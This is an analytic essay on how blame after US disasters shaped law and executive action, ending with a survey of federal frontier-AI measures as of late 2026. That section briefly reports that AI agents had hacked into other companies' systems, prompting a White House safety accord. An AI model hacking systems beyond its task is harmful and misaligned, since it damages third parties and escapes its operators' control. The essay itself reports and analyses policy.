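Equifax and Facebook each focused on one person's conduct when explaining what had gone wrong, years before Congress had a privacy bill that both parties could support. Equifax's former chief executive, Richard Smith, told a House subcommittee in October 2017 that one employee had failed to pass on a warning. Facebook stressed that one researcher had broken its rules. If these explanations were complete, each company only had to remove one person, and Congress had no need to change the law.

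Similar disputes followed the other disasters. People blamed mass shootings on troubled gunmen, the 737 MAX crashes on foreign pilots and the Gulf oil spill on one reckless company. Most of these accounts were partly true, but it is less clear how often they kept a law from passing.

### Causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) that people treat a bad situation as a political problem only once they believe human action can change it. She sorted causes by whether anyone acted deliberately and whether anyone intended the result. An accidental cause involves neither a deliberate act nor an intended result. An intentional cause involves both, as when companies choose profit over controlling pollution, an example given in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*. An inadvertent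 cause is a deliberate act with an unintended result, which includes carelessness. A mechanical cause produces an intended result through a machine, or through people who act like one.

Stone also discussed explanations in which many parts of a complex system fail together. The choice of explanation matters because each makes a different remedy look reasonable.

| Causal story | What it would mean for Deepwater Horizon | Remedy that fits |
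|---|---|---|
| Accident | Deep wells occasionally blow out, however careful the crew | Clean up and compensate the victims |
| Intent | Managers knowingly accepted a deadly risk to save money | Prosecute the managers |
| Negligence | BP was careless in ways that its competitors were not | Make BP pay |
| System failure | Normal industry practice and weak oversight made a blowout likely | New rules for every company |

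Only the last story clearly calls for new rules across the industry. Stone thought such explanations were hard to use in politics because, unlike a story about one careless person, they offer no single culprit and no obvious place to intervene.

Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell drew on 15 crises in "Crisis Exploitation" (2009) to describe the contest over what a crisis means. Some participants dismiss the event as an unfortunate incident with no wider meaning. Others call it a threat to arrangements that deserve protection, and still others see it as proof that those arrangements were faulty. Officials and their critics choose among these positions partly to protect their own careers. Resodihardjo notes in *Blame Games* (2023) that people also ask after a crisis whether anyone could have prevented it.

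### From a first account to a remedy

Equifax had the records of its 2017 data breach, so it could give the first detailed account of what went wrong. In March 2017, its security team had emailed more than 400 people about the software flaw and told them to install the fix within 48 hours. Richard Smith, the former chief executive, testified that the person responsible for passing this on had not done so, and that a later scan had missed the flaw. He did not name anyone, but the day before he testified, Equifax had dismissed a senior vice-president, Graeme Payne, for not forwarding the email.

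Two congressional investigations then produced a different account. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee reported in December 2018 that a device for inspecting network traffic had not worked properly for 19 months because Equifax had let a security certificate expire. Equifax employees noticed the hackers almost as soon as they replaced the certificate. Senate investigators found that a 2015 internal audit had counted more than 8,500 unpatched vulnerabilities. Payne told the House investigators that a company that relied on a senior vice-president to forward every alert had a faulty process.

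Payne had an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports him. If a company receives 300 alerts a year and relies on one person to forward them, someone who forwards 99 percent will still miss three. Dismissing that person does little to prevent further misses unless the company adds a second check.

The Senate investigators also found that Equifax's two main competitors, Experian and TransUnion, had dealt with the same flaw without a known breach. The evidence therefore pointed to a badly run company rather than to one employee or the whole industry. The 2019 settlement fit this account fairly well, since it required better security only from Equifax.

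Facebook at first blamed Aleksandr Kogan, but that explanation did not last as long. The company suspended him and Cambridge Analytica just before newspapers published the story. Kogan complained that both companies were making him a scapegoat. He had broken Facebook's rules, but Facebook had designed the system that gave apps like his so much data. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned the narrower story and told Congress that the failure to protect users was his own mistake. By September 2019 Facebook had suspended tens of thousands of apps from about 400 developers while reviewing their use of data, though it said that many of the apps posed no threat.

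### Pilots and oil companies

After the first 737 MAX crash, much of the discussion was about Lion Air's maintenance and pilots. At a House hearing in May 2019, after the second crash, Sam Graves of Missouri, the committee's senior Republican, argued that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. There was some reason to examine the crews' performance. Another Lion Air crew had faced the same malfunction on the same aircraft the day before the first crash and landed safely, and American investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report said too little about its pilots' performance. But the crew that landed safely had help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, which an airliner should not require.

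Prosecutors focused on Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. He had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS, the software that pushed the plane's nose down, out of the pilots' manual. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and stated that senior managers had not facilitated it. Only Forkner went to trial. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him how much they had changed MCAS, and in March 2022 a jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

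The acquittal shows that blaming individuals can fail even as a way to punish. Prosecutors must prove what one person knew and intended, which is difficult when the relevant knowledge was spread across a large organisation. The manslaughter case against two BP supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon rig also failed. Prosecutors dropped those charges in 2015, three years after BP itself pleaded guilty to manslaughter.

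The dispute over the oil spill was mainly between companies. In May 2010 executives from BP, Transocean (which owned the rig) and Halliburton (which supplied the cement) blamed one another before senators. The next month, leaders of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell's American business told a House subcommittee that they would not have drilled the well as BP had. This argument helped their companies, because Congress would have little reason to restrict the whole industry if only BP had been reckless. But members of the subcommittee had read the four companies' spill response plans and found them nearly identical to BP's. Three of the four plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico.

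In January 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon blowout concluded that the mistakes behind it cast doubt on safety across the industry, partly because Transocean and Halliburton also worked for many other oil companies. The American Petroleum Institute objected that the commission had judged a whole industry by one incident. The objection is fair, but the shared contractors and copied spill plans supported the commission's conclusion better than a single blowout would have.

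A federal judge later ruled that BP had been grossly negligent and assigned it 67 percent of the fault. The ruling is consistent with the commission's findings, because BP could have behaved unusually badly in an industry whose normal standards were also too low.

### The troubled gunman

The shooter's identity is rarely in dispute after a mass shooting, but Texas Public Radio (2015) described a debate over whether to blame dangerous people or dangerous guns. Senator John McCain, for instance, wanted the government to do more to identify people with mental illness and keep guns from them.

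*Using search engine data to gauge public interest in mental health* cites population studies that attribute only around 4 percent of the country's violence to people with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder. Mass shooters are few and unusual, so the figure for them could be much higher, but a policy aimed at mental illness would not affect most gun crime.

Who is to blame for a disaster and what could have prevented it are separate questions. A gunman can be entirely to blame for a massacre that a stricter gun law would have prevented. After a gunman killed 16 children and a teacher in Dunblane, Scotland, in 1996, Britain outlawed most private handguns, and doing so did not require excusing him.

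Americans seem to distinguish between blaming a gunman and blaming other things that contributed to a shooting. In WKMS's *What Influences Attitudes Toward Gun Control Reform?* (2017), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes research by Mark Joslyn and Donald Haider-Markel that used several national polls taken after Sandy Hook, with more than 2,000 respondents in total, and a survey of their own. In their survey, gun owners and non-owners gave the same ratings out of 10 for the blame due to the shooter (9.0), parents (7.1) and popular culture (6.4). But non-owners gave the availability of guns 6.9, compared with 3.9 among owners.

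This gap does not show that beliefs about causes produce opinions about gun laws, because the opinions could instead shape the beliefs. Joslyn and Haider-Markel suspect that people who value their guns are motivated to blame something other than guns. Their earlier research, summarised in a University of Kansas press release, *Professor* (2012), found a similar pattern by party after the shootings at Virginia Tech and in Tucson. Republicans more often blamed the gunman's character and beliefs, while Democrats more often blamed weak gun laws and neglect of the mentally ill.

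### Experiments on blame

Researchers can separate cause from effect by giving randomly chosen people different explanations of the same event. *Gun Policy, Opinion, Tragedy, and Blame Attribution* (Haider-Markel and Joslyn, 2001) did this in a telephone survey of 490 Kansas adults that began six days after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado. One group heard that many people blamed weak gun laws, another heard that many blamed violence in the media, and a control group heard neither. Interviewers then asked everyone who or what was most to blame.

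| Answer | Control group | Told about gun laws | Told about media violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents or family | 40.5% | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| Guns or weak gun control | 3.4% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Violence in the media | 8.8% | 6.9% | 25.9% |

The share of respondents who blamed guns was five times as large after a one-sentence message, although parents remained the most common answer in every group. Some respondents may have just repeated what they had heard. The researchers conclude that such messages mostly work on people whose party already tends to hold that view, because the gun message had a statistically significant effect only among Democrats. But the party samples were small, and the difference between Democrats and Republicans could easily be due to chance. The media message, supposedly a Republican one, had about the same estimated effect in both parties.

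The Columbine experiment did not measure views on policy, but Haider-Markel and Joslyn had done so in a separate experiment just before the shooting. They estimated that 60 percent of people would strongly oppose a law allowing concealed handguns after hearing that it threatened public safety, compared with 41 percent after hearing about the right to self-defence. This experiment varied the argument people heard about the law, not the cause they were given for a disaster, so neither experiment tests every step from blame to regulation.

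In *Framing Layoffs*, Brutger and Guisinger (2021) showed almost 6,000 people in the United States and Canada different news accounts of General Motors factory closings. People readily moved blame from the company to the government. The accounts changed support for trade policy in both countries, but not support for unemployment benefits or retraining. This suggests that a causal story can change support for some policies but not others, even when all of them would respond to the same event.

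The effect may be weaker on a subject people have argued about for decades. The most recent experiment on shootings, which Dolan describes, surveyed 3,000 American adults in the fall of 2024. Some read about a fictional shooting and a Republican politician who blamed mental illness and violent criminals. They were no less supportive of six gun-control policies than people who had read no such statement, and their beliefs about the causes of gun violence did not change. In the group that read nothing, more than 80 percent considered mental illness and violent criminals significant contributors, yet most supported each of the six policies. Blaming individuals evidently does not stop people from wanting regulation. However, reading a single sentence in a survey is much weaker exposure than watching cable news for years.

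Wording can also affect whether people blame an organisation or its staff. In seven experiments, Tang, Koval and colleagues described the same body as an organisation made up of members or as members who made up an organisation. When something went wrong, people held the organisation more responsible if they had read the first description. This gives a company some reason to talk about its people when explaining a failure, but the experiments did not measure support for new rules.

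### When blame decided the outcome

The background-check bill failed even though journalists had shifted blame from individuals toward Congress. *Media Agenda Setting Regarding Gun Violence before and after a Mass Shooting* examined 375 American news pieces from around the time of Sandy Hook. The share that held individuals responsible fell from 63 percent before the shooting to 32 percent after it, while the share that held lawmakers responsible rose from 30 to 66 percent. This case fits poorly with the idea that laws fail mainly where individuals are blamed.

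Shifting blame from the industry to individuals also doesn't explain why Congress failed to pass a privacy law. In 2022 a House committee almost unanimously backed a bill with privacy rules for most of the economy, so members of both parties must have accepted by then that the problem extended far beyond Kogan and Equifax. The dispute over state law stopped the bill.

After Deepwater Horizon, the official finding of systemic failure came too late to help much. The House had passed its drilling bill five months before the commission reported, and by January 2011 Republicans had taken control of the chamber. In 2012 a group of former commissioners gave Congress a D for its response. Investigators usually need many months to establish a systemic cause, while a company can name a culprit within days, so delay probably makes it easier to blame individuals. A late finding can still be useful, however.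 House investigators published their report on the 737 MAX 18 months after the second crash, and Congress passed its certification law three months later. Forkner was indicted the following year, so his indictment cannot have weakened that law.

Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act without waiting for agreement on what had caused the financial crisis. President Obama signed it six months before the official inquiry commission reported, and the commission's members then disagreed. The six Democratic appointees blamed failures of regulation and risk management, three Republicans gave more weight to global credit conditions, and the fourth Republican blamed federal housing policy. Hardly any senior bankers went to prison, and the banks weakened the Volcker Rule without needing to blame the crisis on a few individuals.

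Causal stories had a clearer effect on decisions that a single judge or agency made quickly. The judge in New Orleans blocked the first drilling moratorium because he objected to treating every rig as dangerous after one had failed. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. A second moratorium soon replaced the first.

After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated in December 2018 that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the MCAS software. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly once the agency had reminded them of emergency procedures. FAA officials knew the software was at fault, but they trusted pilots to compensate for it and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second MAX crashed three months later, killing 157 people.

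## Executive action when Congress does not legislate

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 using a power that Congress had given it decades earlier. The grounding was an executive action, meaning an order, agency rule or enforcement decision made without a new statute. Such actions followed most of the disasters that Congress failed to address with a strong law. After Sandy Hook, President Obama announced 23 executive actions before the Senate voted on background checks. After Deepwater Horizon, the Interior Department issued drilling rules that Congress would not pass.

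### Why presidents act alone

An executive order is a written directive from the president to officials in the executive branch, as Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* explains, so a president can sign one while a bill is still stuck in committee. The political scientist William Howell argued in *Power without Persuasion* (2003) that the main advantage is moving first. Opponents in Congress then have to reverse the order by passing a law, which the president can veto. The same veto points that blocked a statute also make the order hard to overturn, at least until the next president takes office.

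But the president cannot impose legal duties on companies or gun owners without authority from the Constitution or an existing statute, which may be decades old and written to address a different problem.

Executive action can lose its effect in four main ways. A successor can revoke it, a court can rule that the statute does not authorise it, Congress can repeal it, or officials can stop enforcing it.

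| Measure | In effect from | What ended or weakened it | Time in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore well control rule | July 28, 2016 | New rule under the next president, July 15, 2019 | Almost 3 years in its original form |
| Social Security records rule | January 18, 2017 | Repeal by Congress, February 28, 2017 | 41 days |
| Bump-stock ban | March 26, 2019 | Supreme Court, June 14, 2024 | Just over 5 years |
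| Executive order on AI | October 30, 2023 | Revocation by the next president, January 20, 2025 | Under 15 months |
| Export rule on AI chips and models | January 13, 2025 | Decision not to enforce it, May 13, 2025 | 4 months |

### Revocation by the next president

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was the most ambitious federal attempt to oversee frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office.

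In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports regular, but it never finished it. Trump could not have cancelled a finished rule just by signing an order, because an agency that wants to repeal a rule generally has to go through rulemaking again and justify the change. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a car-safety rule because officials had not adequately explained why they no longer wanted airbags.

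The offshore well control rule went through the slower process, and the Interior Department finished it six years after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The rule set stricter standards for blowout preventers, required outside checks on them, and made companies monitor risky wells from shore in real time. The next administration loosened the rule in 2019, for example by no longer requiring the government to approve the outside inspectors, but left 274 of the 342 provisions unchanged. In 2023 the Biden administration tightened some of the rest. Companies again had to report equipment failures directly to the regulator, and they had 90 days instead of 120 to begin investigating a failure.

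Each new administration took more than two years to revise the rules, and both revisions built on the existing ones. But a company planning a well that will produce for decades still has to guess what the rules will be after the next election.

### Court rulings and the end of deference

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas fired more than 1,000 rounds into a concert crowd, killing 58 people that night. Many of his rifles had bump stocks, which use recoil to knock the trigger repeatedly against the shooter's finger, so that a semi-automatic rifle fires almost as fast as a machine gun.

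Members of both parties introduced bills to ban bump stocks. The NRA instead called for the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to review the devices, and Paul Ryan, the Republican Speaker of the House, said a regulatory fix would be the smartest and quickest option. The ATF had concluded several times that the 1934 law on machine guns did not cover such devices, but it now decided that the law did. Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat with her own bill, warned that a ban imposed by regulation would end up in court.

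The 1934 law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". In *Garland v. Cargill*, six justices held that a rifle with a bump stock does not meet this definition, because the trigger resets before every shot and the shooter has to keep pushing the gun forward. The three dissenters thought it does, because after a single pull the shooter only has to hold still while the gun keeps firing. Justice Samuel Alito, in the majority, pointed out that Congress could change the law. Four days later, Senate Democrats asked for unanimous consent to do that, and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, objected.

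The ban probably kept many bump stocks off the market for five years. But it also gave Congress a reason not to vote on a more durable law in the months after the massacre, when a bill had its best chance of passing. A bill might well have failed even without the ban.

Two weeks after *Cargill*, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' duty to defer to agencies on ambiguous laws. Under that doctrine, called *Chevron* deference and dating from 1984, a court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judge thought another one was better. Judges can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. (The change did not decide the bump-stock case, because the government had not asked for deference.)

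The decision makes it riskier for an agency to apply an old statute to a new danger, as it usually must after a disaster if Congress passes nothing. But the Court recognised that Congress can explicitly leave a choice to an agency, for instance by telling it to set "appropriate" standards. A new law could therefore still give a regulator wide discretion.

*Loper Bright* may also make some rules more stable. Under *Chevron*, an agency could adopt one reasonable reading of a statute under one president and the opposite reading under the next. The Federal Communications Commission did this repeatedly with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the statute did not allow the commission's latest version. Within that court's territory, a future commission cannot bring the policy back just by reinterpreting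 the statute. Likewise, once a court has held that a statute covers something, a later administration that opposes regulating it has more trouble claiming otherwise.

### Repeal by Congress

Sandy Hook also led to a rule on Social Security records. Federal law bars some people with serious mental illness from owning guns, but the background-check system can stop them only if somebody has reported their names. In 2013 Obama told agencies to share more of their records. The Social Security Administration finished its rule on December 19, 2016, four years after the massacre. Under the rule, the agency would have reported people who received disability benefits for a mental disorder and needed someone else to manage the money, about 75,000 a year.

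The NRA opposed the rule, but so did the American Civil Liberties Union and many disability groups, who argued that being unable to manage money does not make a person dangerous. Their objection was strong and helps explain why some Democrats also opposed the rule.

Congress repealed the reporting rule under the Congressional Review Act, which does not require 60 votes in the Senate. The Senate voted 57 to 43 for repeal, and the majority included Joe Manchin, who had co-written the 2013 background-check amendment. That amendment had failed with 54 votes because it needed 60 to overcome a filibuster, so repealing the rule took fewer votes than passing new gun regulation. The repeal took effect before the agency had to report any names.

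A president will normally veto a resolution against his own administration's rule, so the Act mostly works just after a change of administration. It lets a new Congress repeal rules finished in roughly the last 60 working days of the previous session. An agency that takes four years to respond to a disaster can easily finish its rule in that period. After a repeal, the agency cannot issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law, so the effect can outlast the majority that voted for repeal.

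### Rules that officials do not enforce

Officials can also decline to enforce a rule without formally repealing it. In its last full week, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most capable closed models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model.) Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the rule and told enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime.

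Declining to enforce a rule is the quickest way to disable it, and often the hardest to challenge. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

Regulators can also leave a rule partly unenforced, which attracts less attention. For example, they granted nearly 1,700 waivers from the offshore well control rule in about its first 20 months. Some waivers are sensible, such as when a company's equipment is just as safe, but so many exceptions make the rule weaker in practice than as written.

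### How long executive action lasts

Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) examined executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013. Presidents were more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors whose ideology was far from their own. The president who issued the 2023 AI order and his successor were about as far apart ideologically as two presidents can be. Thrower's sample also includes many orders that later presidents had little reason to contest, so the average lifespan of those orders is a poor guide to how long a controversial safety order will last.

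Statutes can face the same pressure. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that federal programmes were more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted since their creation. But ending a programme usually takes another act of Congress, whereas a president can revoke an executive order alone.

Agency rules fall somewhere in between. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University tracked lawsuits over the first Trump administration's attempts to change regulations and agency policies. The administration lost or backed down in more than three-quarters of these cases, often because officials had skipped a required step or explained their decisions badly. The count excludes unchallenged changes, and a more careful administration would presumably lose less often. Still, it suggests that the slow procedure that delays a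 rule after a disaster also makes the rule somewhat harder to undo later.

### Why some rules survive

The best-known rule to survive covers ghost guns, which people assembled at home from kits without serial numbers. In November 2019 a student used one to kill two other students at Saugus High School in California. Police recovered about 1,600 ghost guns across the country in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The rule, which took effect in August 2022, required serial numbers on many kits and background checks on their buyers.

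In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers working guns and weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire, and a buyer with ordinary tools could finish one popular kit in about 20 minutes. The Court based its decision on the wording of the statute, as it had when it struck down the bump-stock ban under a different statute. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, the Court only had to find that it lawfully covered some kits. Makers of less complete kits can still argue that the law does not cover theirs.

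The ruling also protects the policy somewhat against a hostile president. Trump had ordered a review of Biden's gun rules the month before. His administration could rewrite this rule, but it could not easily claim that the 1968 law excludes the most complete kits, since the Court has said that the law covers them. The administration could still choose not to prosecute the sellers.

Industry support protects other rules. Six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Interior Department required offshore operators to have a formal system for managing safety risks. The rule drew on a voluntary standard that the American Petroleum Institute had published, and it survived the 2019 rollback. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may prefer keeping it to adapting to a new one. But the industry is most likely to defend rules that require little of it.

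### Federal measures on frontier AI in December 2026

Apart from separate export controls on advanced chips, the federal measures in force rest mostly on presidential directives and voluntary promises.

| Measure | What it does | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on a national AI policy, December 2025 | Directs federal officials to challenge state AI laws | A president revokes it |
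| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Sets up voluntary government testing of models with advanced hacking abilities | A president revokes it, agencies neglect it, or companies decline to take part |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, June 2026 | Speeds up national-security agencies' use of frontier models, which must be reliable and controllable | A president rescinds it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies promise safety controls and independent audits | Companies stop keeping their promises |
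| Presidential task force, October 2026 | Studies risks and opportunities | Its deadline passes, or the president dissolves it |

Executive Order 14409 comes closest to a safety regime. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, states that nothing in the section on this process authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so nobody could use it to sue an administration that stopped carrying it out.

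The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the 2023 order, which Trump had rescinded less than 17 months earlier. The emphasis has moved from general AI safety to cybersecurity, and the new order relies on existing funds. Older agreements gave government testers access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they did not cover every frontier company either.

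The new arrangements are also hard for outsiders to check. Officials finalised the voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that they had not published it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no independent expert to catch mistakes. If a later administration quietly relaxed a secret threshold, hardly anyone would know, though some secrecy is reasonable because a public list of hacking tests could help attackers.

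The White House accord followed reports that AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their tools from hacking systems in unintended ways. The accord has some legal weight because the FTC might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, although it would have to choose to bring the case.

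The task force, which Trump calls the "Super Intelligence Force", includes the FTC's chairman and reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to finish, so its conclusions are due in February 2027. It has commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026)). The task force's conclusions will bind nobody unless an agency or Congress acts on them.

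The government also has a much stronger power, which it used on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, the company had to switch both models off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government gave Anthropic no specific details of its security concern (Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026)).

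Commerce lifted the ban on June 30, after 18 days. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, which helps explain how officials could act so fast. They could ban another model just as quickly, but the ban set no safety standard that Anthropic or any other developer had to meet once it ended.

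## Disasters that did produce strong US laws

Congress has sometimes responded to a disaster with strict, lasting rules. It did so in 1962 after the drug thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad, in 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. These laws had to pass much the same veto points as the bills that failed, and each met some of the same obstacles.

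### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought medicines cost too much. A former drug executive said at the hearings that some drugs did not work. A 1938 law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe but not that it was effective, and let them sell it if the agency did not object within 60 days. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required proof of effectiveness and lowered prices. Drug companies, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some Democrats opposed it, according to the agency's historian in its *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. In mid-1962 other senators gutted the bill at a meeting he did not know about.

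Thalidomide was a sedative that women in many countries also took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it since 1960 because the evidence that it was safe was too weak. By late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and it eventually caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects. A cardiologist described the defects to Congress in the spring of 1962, but few newspapers reported the testimony.

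Kefauver's staff then leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*, which published it on July 15. Morton Mintz, who wrote the article, recalls in *Nieman Reports* that Congress rushed to toughen the law. A hearing soon revealed that the American licensee had given doctors 2.5 million "experimental" pills. Seventeen affected babies were born in the United States. The disaster had been public for months, but it became a focusing event in America only when Kefauver's staff, whose bill had stalled, gave a reporter a good story.

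The House approved the final text 347 to 0 on October 4, according to the roll-call database Voteview, and President Kennedy signed it six days later. Companies had to prove a drug's effectiveness in well-controlled studies, get informed consent from the people they tested, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling the drug. They also had to report serious side effects and accept regular factory inspections. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* adds that the agency had to review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938.

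Kefauver lost his price provisions, which Mintz says the industry minded far more than the rest. The main new duty, to prove that a drug works, also had little to do with the disaster, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative and the old safety rule had kept it off the American market. But the controls on experimental drugs did address how thalidomide had reached American patients.

Companies still have to prove that a new drug works, although Congress has relaxed some details. For instance, one good trial with supporting evidence can now be enough. Enforcement has been less steady. Companies withdrew 13 dangerous drugs in the decade to 2002, after many hundreds of deaths, which Mintz blames on weak oversight.

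### *Exxon Valdez* and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990

Bills to create a single national system for oil spills had stalled since 1975, largely over whether it should preempt state laws. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil in March 1989, Congress ended the deadlock by leaving state laws in place. George Mitchell of Maine, the Senate's Democratic leader, had led the fight against preemption. Nancy Pelosi defended her state's privacy law in much the same way in 2022, but the supporters of preemption did not give in.

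The oil industry had argued for years that double hulls, which put a second wall between a tanker's cargo and the sea, did little to prevent spills. Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* cites a Coast Guard estimate that a double hull would have kept up to 60 percent of the spilled oil in the *Exxon Valdez*. *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern 2010) reports that the American Petroleum Institute supported the bill by the time it passed. The industry had also won a cap on companies' liability. According to Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, President George H. W. Bush had threatened to veto the bill without one.

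The House first passed its bill by 375 votes to 5. EPA's internal memo *Oil Spill Bill* (1990) gives the votes on the final version as 99 to 0 in the Senate and 360 to 0 in the House. The Act required double hulls on new tankers and phased out single-hulled ones by 2015. It also made companies plan for large spills and raised shipowners' liability. States could still impose more liability, which worried tanker owners, according to *U.S. OIL SPILL LAW TO CAUSE GROWING TANKER PROBLEM* (Price, 1991). These requirements have stayed in force through every change of government since.

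Most of the Act's rules applied to every tanker, although it also gave the Coast Guard access to mariners' driving records. Congress could easily have blamed just the ship's captain, Joseph Hazelwood, who had been drinking before the accident. A jury acquitted him in March 1990 of operating the ship while drunk.

Twenty years later the same industry escaped a new statute after a much larger spill. Democrats had 55 senators in 1990 and 57 in 2010, plus two independent allies, and almost as many House members as before, but Republicans had become less willing to join them. Taylor told Mulkern that Bush wanted an environmental record to run on, whereas Republican leaders in 2010 saw more to gain from fighting environmentalists. Scott Segal, a lawyer who had worked on the 1990 law for barge operators, recalled that Congress then had so many moderates that it seemed to have four parties. People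 may remember old negotiations as friendlier than they were, but the lopsided votes in 1990 support this account.

Oil workers also had less to fear from the 1990 law than from the bill and moratorium of 2010. Alaska depended on oil at least as heavily as Louisiana did, but requiring double hulls only made oil more expensive to ship and didn't force anyone to stop drilling. The comparison is therefore inexact, because Congress regulated tankers after the first spill but declined to regulate wells after the second.

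Having more time also helped Congress after the Exxon Valdez spill, which happened in a year without a federal election. Congress took almost 17 months to finish the law, whereas Harry Reid shelved his bill 15 weeks after the Deepwater Horizon exploded. By August 1990 the press was paying the oil-spill bill little attention, yet it passed unanimously. This suggests that a bill with almost no opposition can pass even after the public loses interest.

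### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also earning large consulting fees from Enron. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) until early 2001, had tried to stop auditors from selling such services to the companies they audited. Members of both parties sided with the accountants, and Levitt had to settle for a weaker rule.

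In April 2002 the House responded to Enron by passing a mild Republican bill that the accounting profession supported, according to *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005). Paul Sarbanes, the Maryland Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wanted a stricter bill, and Republicans on the committee submitted more than 100 amendments. Sarbanes won over Michael Enzi of Wyoming, the Senate's only certified public accountant, by letting accountants hold up to two seats on a new board that would oversee auditors. The committee then approved the bill 17 to 4, but Senate leaders hoped at best for a vote after the August recess, and opponents thought the pressure for reform after Enron had faded.

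In late June the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. Share prices were already falling, and by July 23 they were down more than a third from a year earlier. From January to July, 77 percent of business stories on the main evening news programmes were about corporate scandals, up from 11 percent in the same months of 2001. One trade newspaper wrote that the accountants' lobbying effectively stopped the day the WorldCom story broke. Senate Republican leaders, who had resisted the bill for months, now asked for a quick vote. On July 25 the House approved the final version 423 to 3, according to Voteview, and the Senate approved it 99 to 0.

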